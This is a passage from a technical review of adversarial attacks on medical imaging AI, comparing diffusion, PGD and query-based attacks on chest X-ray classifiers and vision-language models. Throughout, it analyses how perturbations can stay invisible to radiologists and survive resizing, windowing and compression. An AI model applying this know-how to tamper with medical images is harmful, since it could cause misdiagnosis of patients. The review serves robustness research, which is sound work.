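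An attack with a budget of 4/255 can leave visible grain in dark lung, because radiologists often narrow the range of grey levels on the screen to see into dark areas. If they stretch 64 levels over the full range of the display, a difference of 4 levels looks like a difference of 16. The texture of the grain also matters. In *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*, observers who weren't radiologists could tell two noise patterns apart when the dominant frequency moved by about 0.2 line pairs per centimetre from 1.89, or roughly a tenth. X-ray noise may behave differently from CT noise, but grain that doesn't resemble a detector's own noise could look wrong to a radiologist even if they would still report the same findings.

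By contrast, shifting the whole film sideways by one pixel can change pixel values a lot and still leave the X-ray looking plausible. At the sharp edge of a pacemaker, a pixel might jump from 60 to 220, which is forty times the change that a budget of 4/255 allows. SSIM also falls wherever fine detail no longer lines up. No radiologist would notice or care, because patients never stand in exactly the same place twice. A pixel budget therefore rules out many harmless images, and an attacker who keeps to one gives up changes that would still be clinically plausible.

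Suppose someone smoothly replaces a lung nodule with the texture around it. If the nodule was 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, the edit exceeds a small budget, but SSIM barely changes and the film looks genuine. The reading has changed from a nodule to a normal lung. An edit within a budget of 4/255 could erase a nodule only 4 levels brighter than its surroundings, so even staying within the budget doesn't guarantee the same reading for the faintest findings. Those are also the findings radiologists are most likely to miss or dispute.

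*VSF-Med* (2025) uses an even looser standard. Its test suite adds noise, arrows, interference fringes and grey squares to medical images, and the paper describes these changes as preserving "clinical readability". At the strongest setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, which would give the dark lung patch described earlier an SSIM of about 0.08. Some of these images may be readable, but nobody would mistake them for ordinary radiographs. A grey square of 32 × 32 pixels could also cover a small nodule.

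### A diffusion attack, and a clinician who reread the films

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test on chest X-rays in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They argue that a small pixel distance doesn't make a change plausible, and that an attack has little value if it also changes the disease shown in the image. They attacked classifiers, not vision-language models.

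Their attack never adjusts pixels directly. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works from a text prompt, and proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the original X-ray, and the program adds noise to the compressed version.
2. The generator removes the noise, guided by a short prompt that contains one made-up word.
3. A classifier reads the resulting image.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the text encoder, and with it the meaning of the made-up word, so that the next image misleads the classifier more. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.

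The program keeps the successful image with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original. Because every candidate comes from the generator, the changes should resemble variations among the generator's images, not added grain.

Pal and colleagues compared this attack with three that change pixels directly: the one-step method, PGD, and Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The similarity scores, averaged over their tasks, were:

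| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.52 | 0.81 | 145.6 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.85 | 0.24 | 62.6 |
| Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51.2 |

They measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random film with the disease a higher score than a random film without it. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For atelectasis alone, three classifiers scored:

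| Images | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| One step | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

In a second, multi-disease task, the classifiers judged 15 labels at once, and the diffusion attack lowered their AUROC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the diffusion images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task.

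### Was the comparison with PGD fair?

Pal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion attack is stronger and harder to see. However, they don't report PGD's budget or number of steps, and its similarity score depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of one grey level, the patch of dark lung in the earlier example would score 0.99 instead of 0.83. A fair test would match the attacks on either similarity or damage and compare them on the other. Carlini–Wagner, a pixel attack that tries to keep its changes small, scores much closer to the diffusion attack on LPIPS than PGD does. PGD's poor results may therefore come largely from its settings rather than from a limit of pixel attacks.

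The scoring also favours the diffusion attack. In the multi-disease task, the attack's objective includes a penalty for differences in how VGG19, a network trained on photographs, represents the original and altered images. LPIPS compares images in much the same way, so the attack partly optimised the quality that Pal and colleagues then used to judge it.

Oddly, PGD hardly affected two of the classifiers in the atelectasis task. A thorough white-box attack should push AUROC towards 0, because it raises the score of every healthy film and lowers the score of every diseased one. Finlayson and colleagues reversed every label with PGD on a ResNet-50, according to the survey by Ghamizi and colleagues. Here PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, a smaller drop than a single-step attack caused.

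Pal and colleagues may have made the pixel attacks on DenseNet and then shown the images to the other two networks, which would explain why the one-step attack and PGD badly hurt only DenseNet in the atelectasis task. But PGD brought both of the other networks down to about 0.50 in the multi-disease task, and the paper lists transfer between models as future work, which suggests that each attack used its own target's gradients. PGD could also have failed because it used too few steps or a poorly chosen step size. Whatever the cause, the atelectasis result is weak evidence that ResNet and EfficientNet resist PGD. Outperforming PGD there is also weak evidence of another attack's strength, because PGD had mostly failed.

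The diffusion results also lack a control. Compressing and rebuilding an X-ray loses some fine detail even with a neutral prompt, so a classifier might do worse on the rebuilt film without any attack, but Pal and colleagues don't report AUROC for such films. Loss of detail is unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.39, because it would tend to move the score towards 0.5, not below it. It could account for part of the drop elsewhere.

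### What the clinician's readings can support

Pal and colleagues refer to "the clinician" in the singular and call for several radiologists in future work, so one person probably read all the images. They don't report the number of images. The percentages would fit as few as 49 images in the atelectasis task, with two readings changed, and 42 in the multi-disease task, with 11 changed. If the multi-disease sample were that small, the 95% confidence interval around 73.8% would run from about 59% to 85%. The 73.8% figure appears in the abstract but not in the results section, which gives only the 95.9%.

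The clinician read only the diffusion images, so the study can't show that the diffusion attack preserves readings better than PGD, even though it scores better on SSIM. The study also reports no figure for how often the clinician would read the same unaltered film differently a second time, so some of the changed readings may be ordinary inconsistency.

The drop from 95.9% to 73.8% may only mean that there were more findings to disagree about, not that the multi-disease attack distorts films more. If the clinician judged all 15 labels and had an independent 2% chance of changing each one, all 15 would stay the same on 0.98¹⁵ of the films, or 73.9%. That 2% is lower than the 4.1% rate of change for atelectasis. The paper doesn't explain what counted as a changed interpretation, so this is only one possibility.

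Of the remaining 26.2%, only the films whose correct reading stayed the same still count as adversarial examples. If an effusion has really disappeared from the film and the classifier no longer reports it, the classifier is right. If the film now suggests a different disease from the one the classifier names, the classifier may still be wrong, but the correct reading has changed. If the clinician merely wavered, the film is still a valid example. Telling these cases apart would require a second reading of the originals. Without one, the cautious choice is to leave all of these films out of any success rate, which would hardly matter in the atelectasis task.

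Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a model that writes answers. In principle, the generator could use a loss on the written answer instead of the classifier's loss, because the gradient would pass back through it in the same way. Pal and colleagues name vision-language systems as a possible target.

### Asking readers whether an image is real

An earlier reader study, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), tested the other half of the clinical claim. It trained neural networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms with cancer. The edits changed a diagnostic model's output in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly. As with CT-GAN, a model that detects a convincing inserted tumour has arguably classified the image correctly.

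Five breast-imaging readers then viewed 436 images, half of them edited, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and edited images with the differences shown, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes spotted, before | Real images accepted, before | Fakes spotted, after | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
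| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Radiologists in this study spotted 29% to 71% of the fakes, but that range means little unless we also know how they judged the real images. Reader 5 caught 44% of the fakes but also failed to accept 39% of the genuine mammograms, which is close to guessing. Reader 3 caught fewer fakes but accepted every genuine image. Training clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 spotted more fakes afterwards, mostly by becoming more suspicious of all images, real or fake.

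Zhou and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis, so their study can't show whether the edits changed one. They expect a radiologist to catch a faint perturbation more easily than a convincing edit. This assumes that the radiologist looks at the X-ray instead of just signing off the model's report.

A reader study can test both whether radiologists notice that an image was altered and how the alteration affects their clinical judgment. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists viewed 30 modified and 30 original mammograms. They rated how likely they would be to recall each patient, using a five-point scale, and marked each image as real or modified.

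Warning radiologists that some X-rays are fake makes a large difference. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study of entirely synthetic X-rays in which only 41% of 17 radiologists noticed unprompted that some images were artificial. Once told, they distinguished real from synthetic images with 75% accuracy on average. Their accuracy on chest X-rays ranged from 62% to 78%, according to SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake*. Radiologists in hospitals get no such warning, so the 41% figure is closer to practice.

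The telltale signs in that study included overly smooth bones, very straight spines and lungs that were too symmetrical. These signs would not help detect a perturbed X-ray, because it keeps the patient's own bones and lungs.

### New X-rays from altered reports

*CoRPA* departs furthest from the original film. It changes the list of clinical concepts taken from a patient's report, sometimes swapping one sign of a disease for another, such as "fluid" for "meniscus sign" (the curved upper edge of fluid beside the lung), and sometimes adding signs of a second disease. It then rewrites the report to match and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an X-ray from the text.

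The generator works from the report alone, so the new X-ray shows no particular person, and its ribs and heart differ from the original patient's. Pixel budgets and SSIM don't apply because the new film is not an edited version of an existing one. It can be judged only on whether it looks real and shows what the altered report describes.

The method was used to produce 14,360 images from 3,590 films and test seven classifiers. On average, 47.3% of attacks counted as successful when the altered signs belonged to the same disease, and 88.2% when they introduced a second one. For images with a second disease, a classifier counted as fooled unless it ranked both diseases in its top two, which is a demanding standard.

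These rates depend on the generator having drawn the findings correctly. A consultant radiologist with over 15 years of experience chose the concepts, but the paper reports no reading of the generated X-rays. The classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.65–0.85 on real X-rays to 0.52–0.55 on generated ones. All seven classifiers could have scored near chance because they are fragile or because the generated X-rays didn't show the findings. Generating X-rays from the unaltered reports would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

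The CoRPA images may still be useful for testing whether a classifier handles unusual combinations of signs, if a radiologist confirms that the signs are there.

### When radiologists disagree about the original

Ghamizi and colleagues dispute the assumption behind "reads it as before", that a chest X-ray has a settled reading to begin with. They cite an old estimate by L. H. Garland that radiologists misread 32% of abnormal chest films in retrospective tests, though the everyday error rate, with normal films included, was 3% to 4%. They also describe how radiologists can err by judging a disease likely because examples come easily to mind, or by looking for evidence that confirms a first guess. They conclude that an image one physician considers adversarial may seem legitimate to another.

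When a paper counts an altered X-ray as misclassified, it often relies on a label from a public dataset, and that label may be wrong. In the collections that Ghamizi and colleagues used, the labels come from written reports, not from a fresh reading of each film. Software produced the labels for two of the collections, and physicians annotated the reports for only 27% of the images in the third. *CoRPA* gives an example of software misreading a report, in which an automatic labeller extracted pneumonia when the abnormal finding was enlarged lymph nodes.

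Ghamizi and colleagues propose scoring a model by the overlap between its k most probable diseases and the k most probable in the reference labels. With k = 3, a model whose top three include two of the reference's top three scores two thirds. The choice of k changes which model looks most robust. Under white-box attack on X-rays from one collection, the model trained on that collection did best at k = 1, with 13.8%. At k = 3 it scored 21.4%, and a model trained on a Spanish collection did best with 34.9%. The measure requires a reference ranking, but most reports mention diseases without ranking them.

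Another way to judge plausibility is to compare how radiologists split over the original and altered films. Suppose three out of five see pneumonia in the original, and a different but equally skilled five split three to two again over the altered version. The alteration hasn't visibly changed the reading, even though the film has no single correct one. If a model switches from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" between the two, it has moved from one defensible answer to another. That instability is worrying, but it isn't the same as missing a disease that all five can see. An attack on films that every reader agrees about would give much clearer evidence that the model was misled.

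### Who has looked at the altered images

Several attack papers mention judges with medical training, but in the work on vision-language models the judges mostly assessed text:

| Study | What the judges saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Generated reports | Whether the report described the disease |
| Yang and colleagues | Stored reports | Whether the report was false |
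| Ghosh and colleagues | Model outputs | How much the attack had changed the text |
| *CoRPA* | Phrases from reports | Which disease each phrase indicated |
| Pal and colleagues | Altered chest X-rays | Whether the diagnosis had changed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Altered mammograms | Whether the image was real |

Of the chest X-ray attacks discussed so far, only the one by Pal and colleagues was clearly reviewed by a clinician, and that review didn't include PGD images. The evidence that a perturbation is hard to see is usually closer to that in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), which visually compares clean and altered X-rays and describes changes of up to 0.021, or about five grey levels, as "imperceptible to the human eye". Pal and colleagues, however, found visible PGD patterns in the lungs and the centre of the chest. Both findings may be right,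 since Pal and colleagues could have used a larger perturbation budget. A small figure in a paper can also hide grain that would show on a diagnostic monitor.

Researchers who create medical images for harmless purposes often don't have human readers assess them either. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic images. Of these, 101 reported an automated quality score, and only 50 included evidence from human readers.

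Other branches of medical imaging have suitable methods. In *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a pathologist who didn't know the labels read the original and altered versions of 20 tissue images that had fooled a model. The researchers included duplicates to allow for the pathologist's inconsistency, a control that the chest X-ray study lacks. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, but each radiologist saw a given exam with a different amount of blurring, so the researchers could compare many versions of one exam without showing any reader the same exam twice.

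A study of perturbed chest X-rays could combine the two designs. Each radiologist would see one version of each film, either the original, a PGD version, or a version with random noise of the same size, and would reread a few films weeks later. They would first write down their findings without any warning. At the end, they would learn of the tampering and mark the films that looked wrong. The random noise would separate the effect of a slightly grainier film from the effect of the pattern the attacker computed.

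## How far plausibility limits the attack

If an altered X-ray has to look ordinary, the attacker may have too little room to do much harm. The argument has three steps:

1. A plausible image must stay close to the original.
2. If two images are close, their embeddings are close too.
3. A small movement of the embedding can't change much, so plausible attacks are weak.

The second step is true of the encoders in use, but it offers little comfort unless the encoder is very insensitive to small changes.

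### How far a small change can move an embedding

Write ψ for the image encoder, x for the original film and δ for the perturbation, and let ‖·‖ stand for straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. Then for some number K,

‖ψ(x + δ) − ψ(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

K is the most the encoder's embedding can move per unit of change in the image, so a small budget keeps the embedding nearly still only if K is small.

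If every pixel of a 224 × 224 film with values from 0 to 1 moves by the full budget of 4/255 (0.0157), the perturbation has length 0.0157 × 224, or about 3.5. Embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the inequality rules out nothing when K is 0.57 or more. An attacker seldom needs to move an embedding that far. Restrepo and colleagues found that two random chest X-rays have a similarity of about 0.94 in CLIP, so their embeddings are only about 0.35 apart. The inequality would allow a move of that size even with K at 0.1.

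Changing what a system retrieves can take even less. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.94 to one stored film and 0.93 to another, and the two stored films have a similarity of 0.94 to each other. Moving the query's embedding by 0.03 in the right direction puts the second film ahead. To rule this out at 4/255, K would have to be below about 0.008. The third step of the argument therefore fails where stored films have very similar embeddings, because a small movement can reorder the results.

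MedSigLIP spreads chest X-rays out more, with random pairs about 0.96 apart, so an attacker would have to move an X-ray's embedding nearly three times as far to reach that of another random X-ray. This helps the defender only if MedSigLIP isn't also more sensitive to pixel changes, and the spread of its embeddings doesn't show whether it is.

These figures are the sensitivity an attack would need, not measurements of any encoder. Attack results are indirect evidence that real models are sensitive enough. Finlayson and colleagues reversed every label of their pneumothorax classifier with a budget of 0.02. But the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened kept nearly half its accuracy under a larger budget, so developers can make the second step more reassuring by changing how they train the model.

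### The budget binds harder without gradients

K describes the worst direction in which an image can change, which an attacker has to find. In the earlier linear example, a random pattern moved the score 224 times less than an aligned pattern with the same budget. To match the aligned change at 4/255, random noise would need a budget 3.5 times the full range from black to white, which is impossible. A plausibility limit can therefore make an attacker without gradients nearly harmless even if it barely restrains one who has them.

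An attacker without the weights can sometimes recover the slopes by querying the model. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* did this to two sizes of MedGemma (4 and 27 billion parameters) and to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, using the scores that each model gave to possible next words. On multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, the attack changed more than 40% of the answers that were originally correct.

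Counting only those cases keeps the models' original errors out of the rate, which many of the studies discussed earlier don't do. But the figure combines radiology with tissue slides and electrocardiograms, and it includes only changes in the letter a model chose in a restricted multiple-choice setting, which is the mildest kind of harm.

Estimating slopes from outside the model takes many measurements because a film has so many pixels. For a film of 50,176 pixels, 1,000 measurements with random patterns recover only about √(1,000/50,176), or 14%, of the gradient's length. The study's attack favoured low-frequency patterns, which change smoothly across the image. There are far fewer smooth patterns than pixels, so the attacker has fewer slopes to estimate but misses any weakness that only a fine pattern would exploit.

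The attacker's other option is to use a surrogate model, which works better the more closely it resembles the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* altered everyday photographs so that LLaVA would describe them wrongly. With the same perturbation budget each time, the success rate was 55.4% when the surrogate was CLIP-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA itself uses, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without text.

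Results in the same paper suggest that a low success rate at a small budget does not show that a model is safe. With one surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the attack misled GPT-4o and Gemini at most 20% of the time. When the attacker used three CLIP surrogates and varied the image at random during the search, the rates were 80.0% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, apparently with half the budget. The attacker had become better at guessing which direction of change would work, while the limit on the size of the change was, if anything, tighter.

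The limit on how much an attacker can change an image still matters when the attacker relies on surrogate models. The success rate of the Medusa attack by Shang and colleagues fell from 87% to 14% on one retriever as this limit was tightened. For the planted images of Yang and colleagues, however, larger changes eventually stopped making the attack more effective.

### The cost of staying grey

A chest X-ray is grey, but most image encoders take three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In a grey image the three are equal. If an attacker changes them by different amounts, the image will have specks of colour that a radiologist or a one-line program could spot.

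Let the slopes of the objective L at one pixel be g_R, g_G and g_B. If each channel can move by ε on its own, the attacker moves each one in whichever direction raises L, and the first-order gain is

ε · (|g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|)

If all three have to move together, the attacker can choose only one direction, and the gain is

ε · |g_R + g_G + g_B|

A grey change to a pixel never gains more than the best colour change. Suppose the slopes for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. A colour change gains 0.9ε by raising red and blue and lowering green. A grey change gains only 0.3ε, because brightening the pixel also raises green, which reduces the gain. If all three slopes were positive, the two gains would be equal. If the slopes were 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, a grey change would gain nothing, because they sum to zero.

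How much weaker a grey attack is overall depends on how often the three channels' slopes at a pixel differ in sign. If the slopes were independent and scattered symmetrically around zero, the grey gain would average 1/√3 of the colour gain, or 58%. An attacker could make up the difference by raising the budget from 4/255 to about 7/255, as long as the linear approximation held. Encoders trained on photographs may also contain filters that compare colours, such as red minus green. A grey attack can't exploit these filters, because changing all three channels equally doesn't change their output.

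As this calculation predicts, the query-only study of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL found that attacks worked consistently better on colour images than when only brightness could change. The researchers attribute the gap to the loss of freedom, but the formula does not always predict a gap for query-only attacks. Restricting changes to brightness also leaves the attacker with a third as many slopes to estimate, and when the slopes are independent and queries are few, that saving exactly cancels the loss in the formula. The study's attacker may have made enough queries for the lost freedom to matter, or the slopes may have disagreed more often than they would by chance. Tissue slides could also be easier to attack than radiographs for reasons unrelated to colour.

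Some systems convert every upload to greyscale, whether or not anyone looks at the film. If the software calculates one brightness value per pixel and copies it to all three channels, a colour perturbation loses most of its effect. A common formula weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. For the first pixel above, raising red and blue by ε and lowering green by ε would reduce the grey value by 0.17ε. Because brightening this pixel raises the objective, the objective would fall by 0.05ε instead of rising by 0.9ε.

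### Keeping out of the region that matters

Plausibility also limits where an attacker can change the image. Changes to the lungs might affect how the X-ray is read, so MedFocusLeak, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, alters only patches outside the region that a segmentation program has marked as diagnostic. Its budget of 16/255 is large, on the assumption that nobody needs those parts of the image for a diagnosis.

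The attack's main score, introduced earlier, multiplies misdirection (a language model's grade for changes to important diagnostic details) by the altered image's similarity to the original. An attack therefore can't score well by wrecking the image or by leaving the answer alone. Over a collection of 1,000 medical images of several kinds, the results were:

| Model | Type | Misdirection | Similarity | Product |
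|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The attack still misleads at least the open general-purpose models when it changes only the background. The two closed models did better. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning, in which they include Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, resist such attacks better. These models also differ from the others in encoder, size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

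Smaller budgets weakened the attack without stopping it. Against Qwen2.5-VL, misdirection was 0.74 at 16/255, 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.43 at 4/255. Against MedVLM-R1, it was 0.39, 0.29 and 0.25. Some of the lower scores may come mostly from a model wording its answer differently from one run to the next. Subtracting that effect would require a score for unaltered or randomly noised images.

The similarity score is a weak check on plausibility. It comes from Med-CLIP, a medical matching model, so it compares embeddings rather than what a person would see. A similarity of 0.85 is close to the average of about 0.83 that Restrepo and colleagues measured in BiomedCLIP between random chest X-rays from different patients. The comparison is rough because the two encoders may spread images differently and the collection was not all X-rays. Still, a score at that level can't establish that the altered image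 looks the same as the original.

The product also penalises visible changes only lightly. When the perturbation budget for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 4/255 to 16/255, similarity fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, so the product rose from 0.39 to 0.63. An attacker maximising this score would choose the larger budget, even if a radiologist could see the grain.

The three medical interns who rated the attack's effect on the text also rated how well it preserved image quality. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two attacks that weren't confined to the background. This supports confining changes to the background as a way to make them less conspicuous. However, image quality ratings don't show whether the interns would have made the same diagnosis from the original and altered images.

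It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the image alone. The paper's conclusion describes changes to both the image and the text given to the model, which would be a more powerful attack than altering only the X-ray. On Qwen2.5-VL, the full method scored 0.74 for misdirection, a version labelled "only image" scored 0.47, and one labelled "only text" scored 0.62. But the "only text" version has an image similarity of 0.81, which would be 1 if the image were unchanged. The labels may therefore describe how the attacker constructed the target that the image was moved towards. If the full attack does alter the text as well, 0.47 is the fairer figure for an attack that alters only the X-ray.

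On a chest X-ray, hardly any part of the body is background. Radiologists check the ribs and shoulders for fractures, the neck for the position of tubes, and the area under the diaphragm for free air. If a segmentation program marks only the lungs, the attack could alter all of these areas. The black border outside the body has no diagnostic value, but it is perfectly smooth, so grain of 16 levels would be visible there. Ghosh and colleagues expect their attack to do worse on images with little background, and give tissue slides as the example.

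### Concentrating on the region that matters

By contrast, *Grounding-Driven Attack* argues that an attacker should concentrate on the parts of the image that a caption describes, and that changes to the background transfer poorly because different encoders attend to different parts of it. A language model writes the caption, and a CLIP encoder marks the matching pixels.

The paper gives its budget as 8/255, but this is an average over the whole image and not a cap on each pixel. With its default settings, every pixel gets a fifth of the average, or 1.6 grey levels, and the attacker shares out the rest according to how strongly each pixel matches the caption. If the matching region covered exactly a tenth of the picture, with nothing marked elsewhere, the allowance inside it would be

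1.6 + (0.8 × 8) / 0.1 = 65.6 grey levels

That is a quarter of the range from black to white, in the part of the film a radiologist would look at first. If the region covered half the picture, the allowance would be 14.4 levels. The paper's marking is gradual, so real allowances would be more even, but some pixels can still change by far more than 8 levels.

On everyday photographs, concentrating the changes rather than spreading the same average evenly raised the attack's success rate from 48.8% to 55.4% on LLaVA and from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. The concentrated attack also scored higher on SSIM than the strongest earlier attack, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. But SSIM averages over the whole picture, so sparing a large background can outweigh heavy damage to a small region. This may not matter for photographs of dogs, but on an X-ray, heavy damage to the lungs could hide the finding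 that the attack is meant to make the model miss, and the correct reading would then change too.

The chest X-ray test used the same configuration on 100 films, and GPT-4.1 got 61% of them wrong. The paper doesn't report an error rate for the unaltered films, so it is unclear how many of those errors the attack caused. The paper defines a success as a correct answer that becomes wrong, but its tables also list "success rates" for unaltered images, so those rates must include all errors. In a test with ten classes of small photographs, GPT-4o was wrong on 2.2% of the originals and 32.0% of the altered versions, so the attack accounts for about 30 points. On questions about text in photographs, the same model was wrong on 19.4% of the originals and 43.0% of the altered images. Errors without an attack are likely to be more common on the X-rays.

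The two papers' results are compatible, even though their conclusions about the background differ. Removing the term that draws the model's attention away from the diagnostic region lowered MedFocusLeak's misdirection score from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.39 to 0.30 on MedVLM-R1. Changing the background may therefore be a weak attack unless the attacker also gets the model to rely on the background. To measure how much an attack weakens when it is restricted to certain regions, someone would have to attack the same X-rays inside and outside the lungs, with the same per-pixel limit and objective.

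### Twelve bits, eight bits and the viewing window

Attack papers define their budgets for 8-bit images, which have 256 grey levels. Hospital radiographs often have 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, so one step on the 8-bit scale equals about 16 on the 12-bit scale. A budget of 2/255, among the smallest in the literature, therefore allows each pixel in a 12-bit radiograph to change by about 32 levels.

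Whether anyone sees those 32 levels depends on the window, the range of values that the viewing software stretches from black to white. With all 4,096 levels on the screen, the change covers less than 1% of the range. If a radiologist narrows the window to the 1,024 levels from 1,000 to 2,023 to look into the lungs, the change covers about 3% of the range and is four times as strong on the screen. The same window hides changes that stay below 1,000, where everything is black, so a pixel that the attacker raised from 800 to 832 looks exactly as before.

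The model's input is also limited to a window of pixel values, because a program has to convert the 12-bit X-ray into the 8-bit image that most encoders expect. If an attacker alters the 12-bit file without knowing the program's settings, part of the perturbation may fall outside the window and disappear. An attacker who alters an exported 8-bit copy avoids this problem.

Rounding a 12-bit film to 8 bits adds some noise to the attack but leaves its effect on the model's score nearly as strong. A change of 5 levels in the 12-bit film is under a third of one 8-bit step, so rounding erases it in about two thirds of the pixels. In the remaining third, the change moves the value across a rounding boundary and becomes a full step, so the average change over many pixels stays about the same.

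Resizing does more damage to fine patterns. When software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to the 896 × 896 that MedGemma takes, each new pixel replaces about five old ones. If the software averages them, changes that randomly brighten some and darken others mostly cancel, and a typical change shrinks by a factor of 2.3. For an encoder that takes 224 × 224 pixels, each new pixel replaces about 84 old ones and the factor is 9. A change that is the same across each group survives averaging, but it gives the full-size X-ray a coarser grain, which may be easier to see.

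A crude resizing program may keep one pixel from each group instead of averaging the group. A change to the kept pixels then reaches the model at full strength, although it alters only one in 84 pixels of the film that a radiologist would view.

JPEG compression also preserves coarse changes better than fine ones. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. In the example table published with the JPEG standard, the rounding step is 99 for the finest pattern and 11 for one of the coarsest. Changing every pixel in a block by 2 grey levels can alter the strength of one pattern by at most 16. Rounding will usually remove such a change from the finest pattern but may preserve it in the coarse one.

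These losses hinder an attacker who ignores the processing more than one who accounts for it when computing the perturbation. Smooth perturbations like those in the query-only study should survive better than fine-grained ones. The researchers describe theirs as resembling "benign preprocessing or encoding artifacts", so a technician who noticed one might attribute it to a poor export.

### Does the radiologist see what the model receives?

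A radiologist usually reads the full-size image and adjusts the window while reading. The model receives a smaller copy with fewer grey levels and one fixed window, so its pixel values differ from those the radiologist sees. An attacker can alter the image before or after this copy is made.

If the attacker tampers with the X-ray before the model's copy is made, both versions carry the perturbation. Mirsky and colleagues had this kind of access in their hospital test, where they intercepted scans between the scanner's workstation and the image store. Plausibility limits the attacker most with this kind of access. The changes have to escape notice at full size, under any window the radiologist chooses, and then survive the conversion that produces the model's copy.

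If an attacker alters the image after the model's copy is made, for instance through the malicious browser extension that Clusmann and colleagues describe, the radiologist's film is unchanged. The model's copy could be covered in grain and nobody would see it during an ordinary reading, so the need to look plausible no longer limits the attack. The attacker also has less use for a perturbation, because someone who controls the copy could replace it with another patient's film, which requires no gradients. A subtle change is worth the trouble only if someone might later compare the two versions, or if software checks that the copy belongs to the right patient.

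When a patient uploads an X-ray to a commercial service, a radiologist may never see it. The image must pass any automatic checks the service runs, but it needs to look ordinary to a person only if someone examines it later in a dispute. An insurer that reviews one claim in a hundred would give a fraudster some reason to keep the image plausible, but much less than a doctor who reads every X-ray.

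### Attacks made from ordinary processing

The first step of the argument also fails when a radiologist does look, because a plausible image can be far from the original in its pixel values. This can happen with images made by diffusion models or, more simply, when someone adjusts the brightness curve in a viewing program. With values from 0 to 1, raising every pixel to the power 0.8 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.57, a change of 19 grey levels out of 255. That is nearly five times a budget of 4/255, and radiologists routinely make adjustments of this size.

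Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, built an attack entirely from such operations. It combines three stages that an image might pass through on its way to a model:

- Shading multiplies the image by a smooth field that is brighter in some places than others, as uneven exposure might.
- Display changes the window, the brightness curve and the number of grey levels.
- Delivery shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compresses it.

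The attacker can apply one, two or all three of these, always in that order, giving seven combinations. A search tries different settings and keeps those that push the model furthest towards the wrong answer. It needs the model's similarity scores but no gradients. To keep the result plausible, Chen and colleagues required an SSIM of at least 0.9 or 0.8, both over the whole image and over the body alone. If a version fell below the limit, they blended it with the original until it passed.

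They tested four medical matching models on 100 chest X-rays with disease and 100 without. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The single stages and the first of the two combined columns allow an SSIM down to 0.8:

| Model | Unaltered | Shading only | Display only | Delivery only | Worst of seven, SSIM ≥ 0.8 | Worst of seven, SSIM ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-CLIP | 85.5 | 68.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 33.5 |
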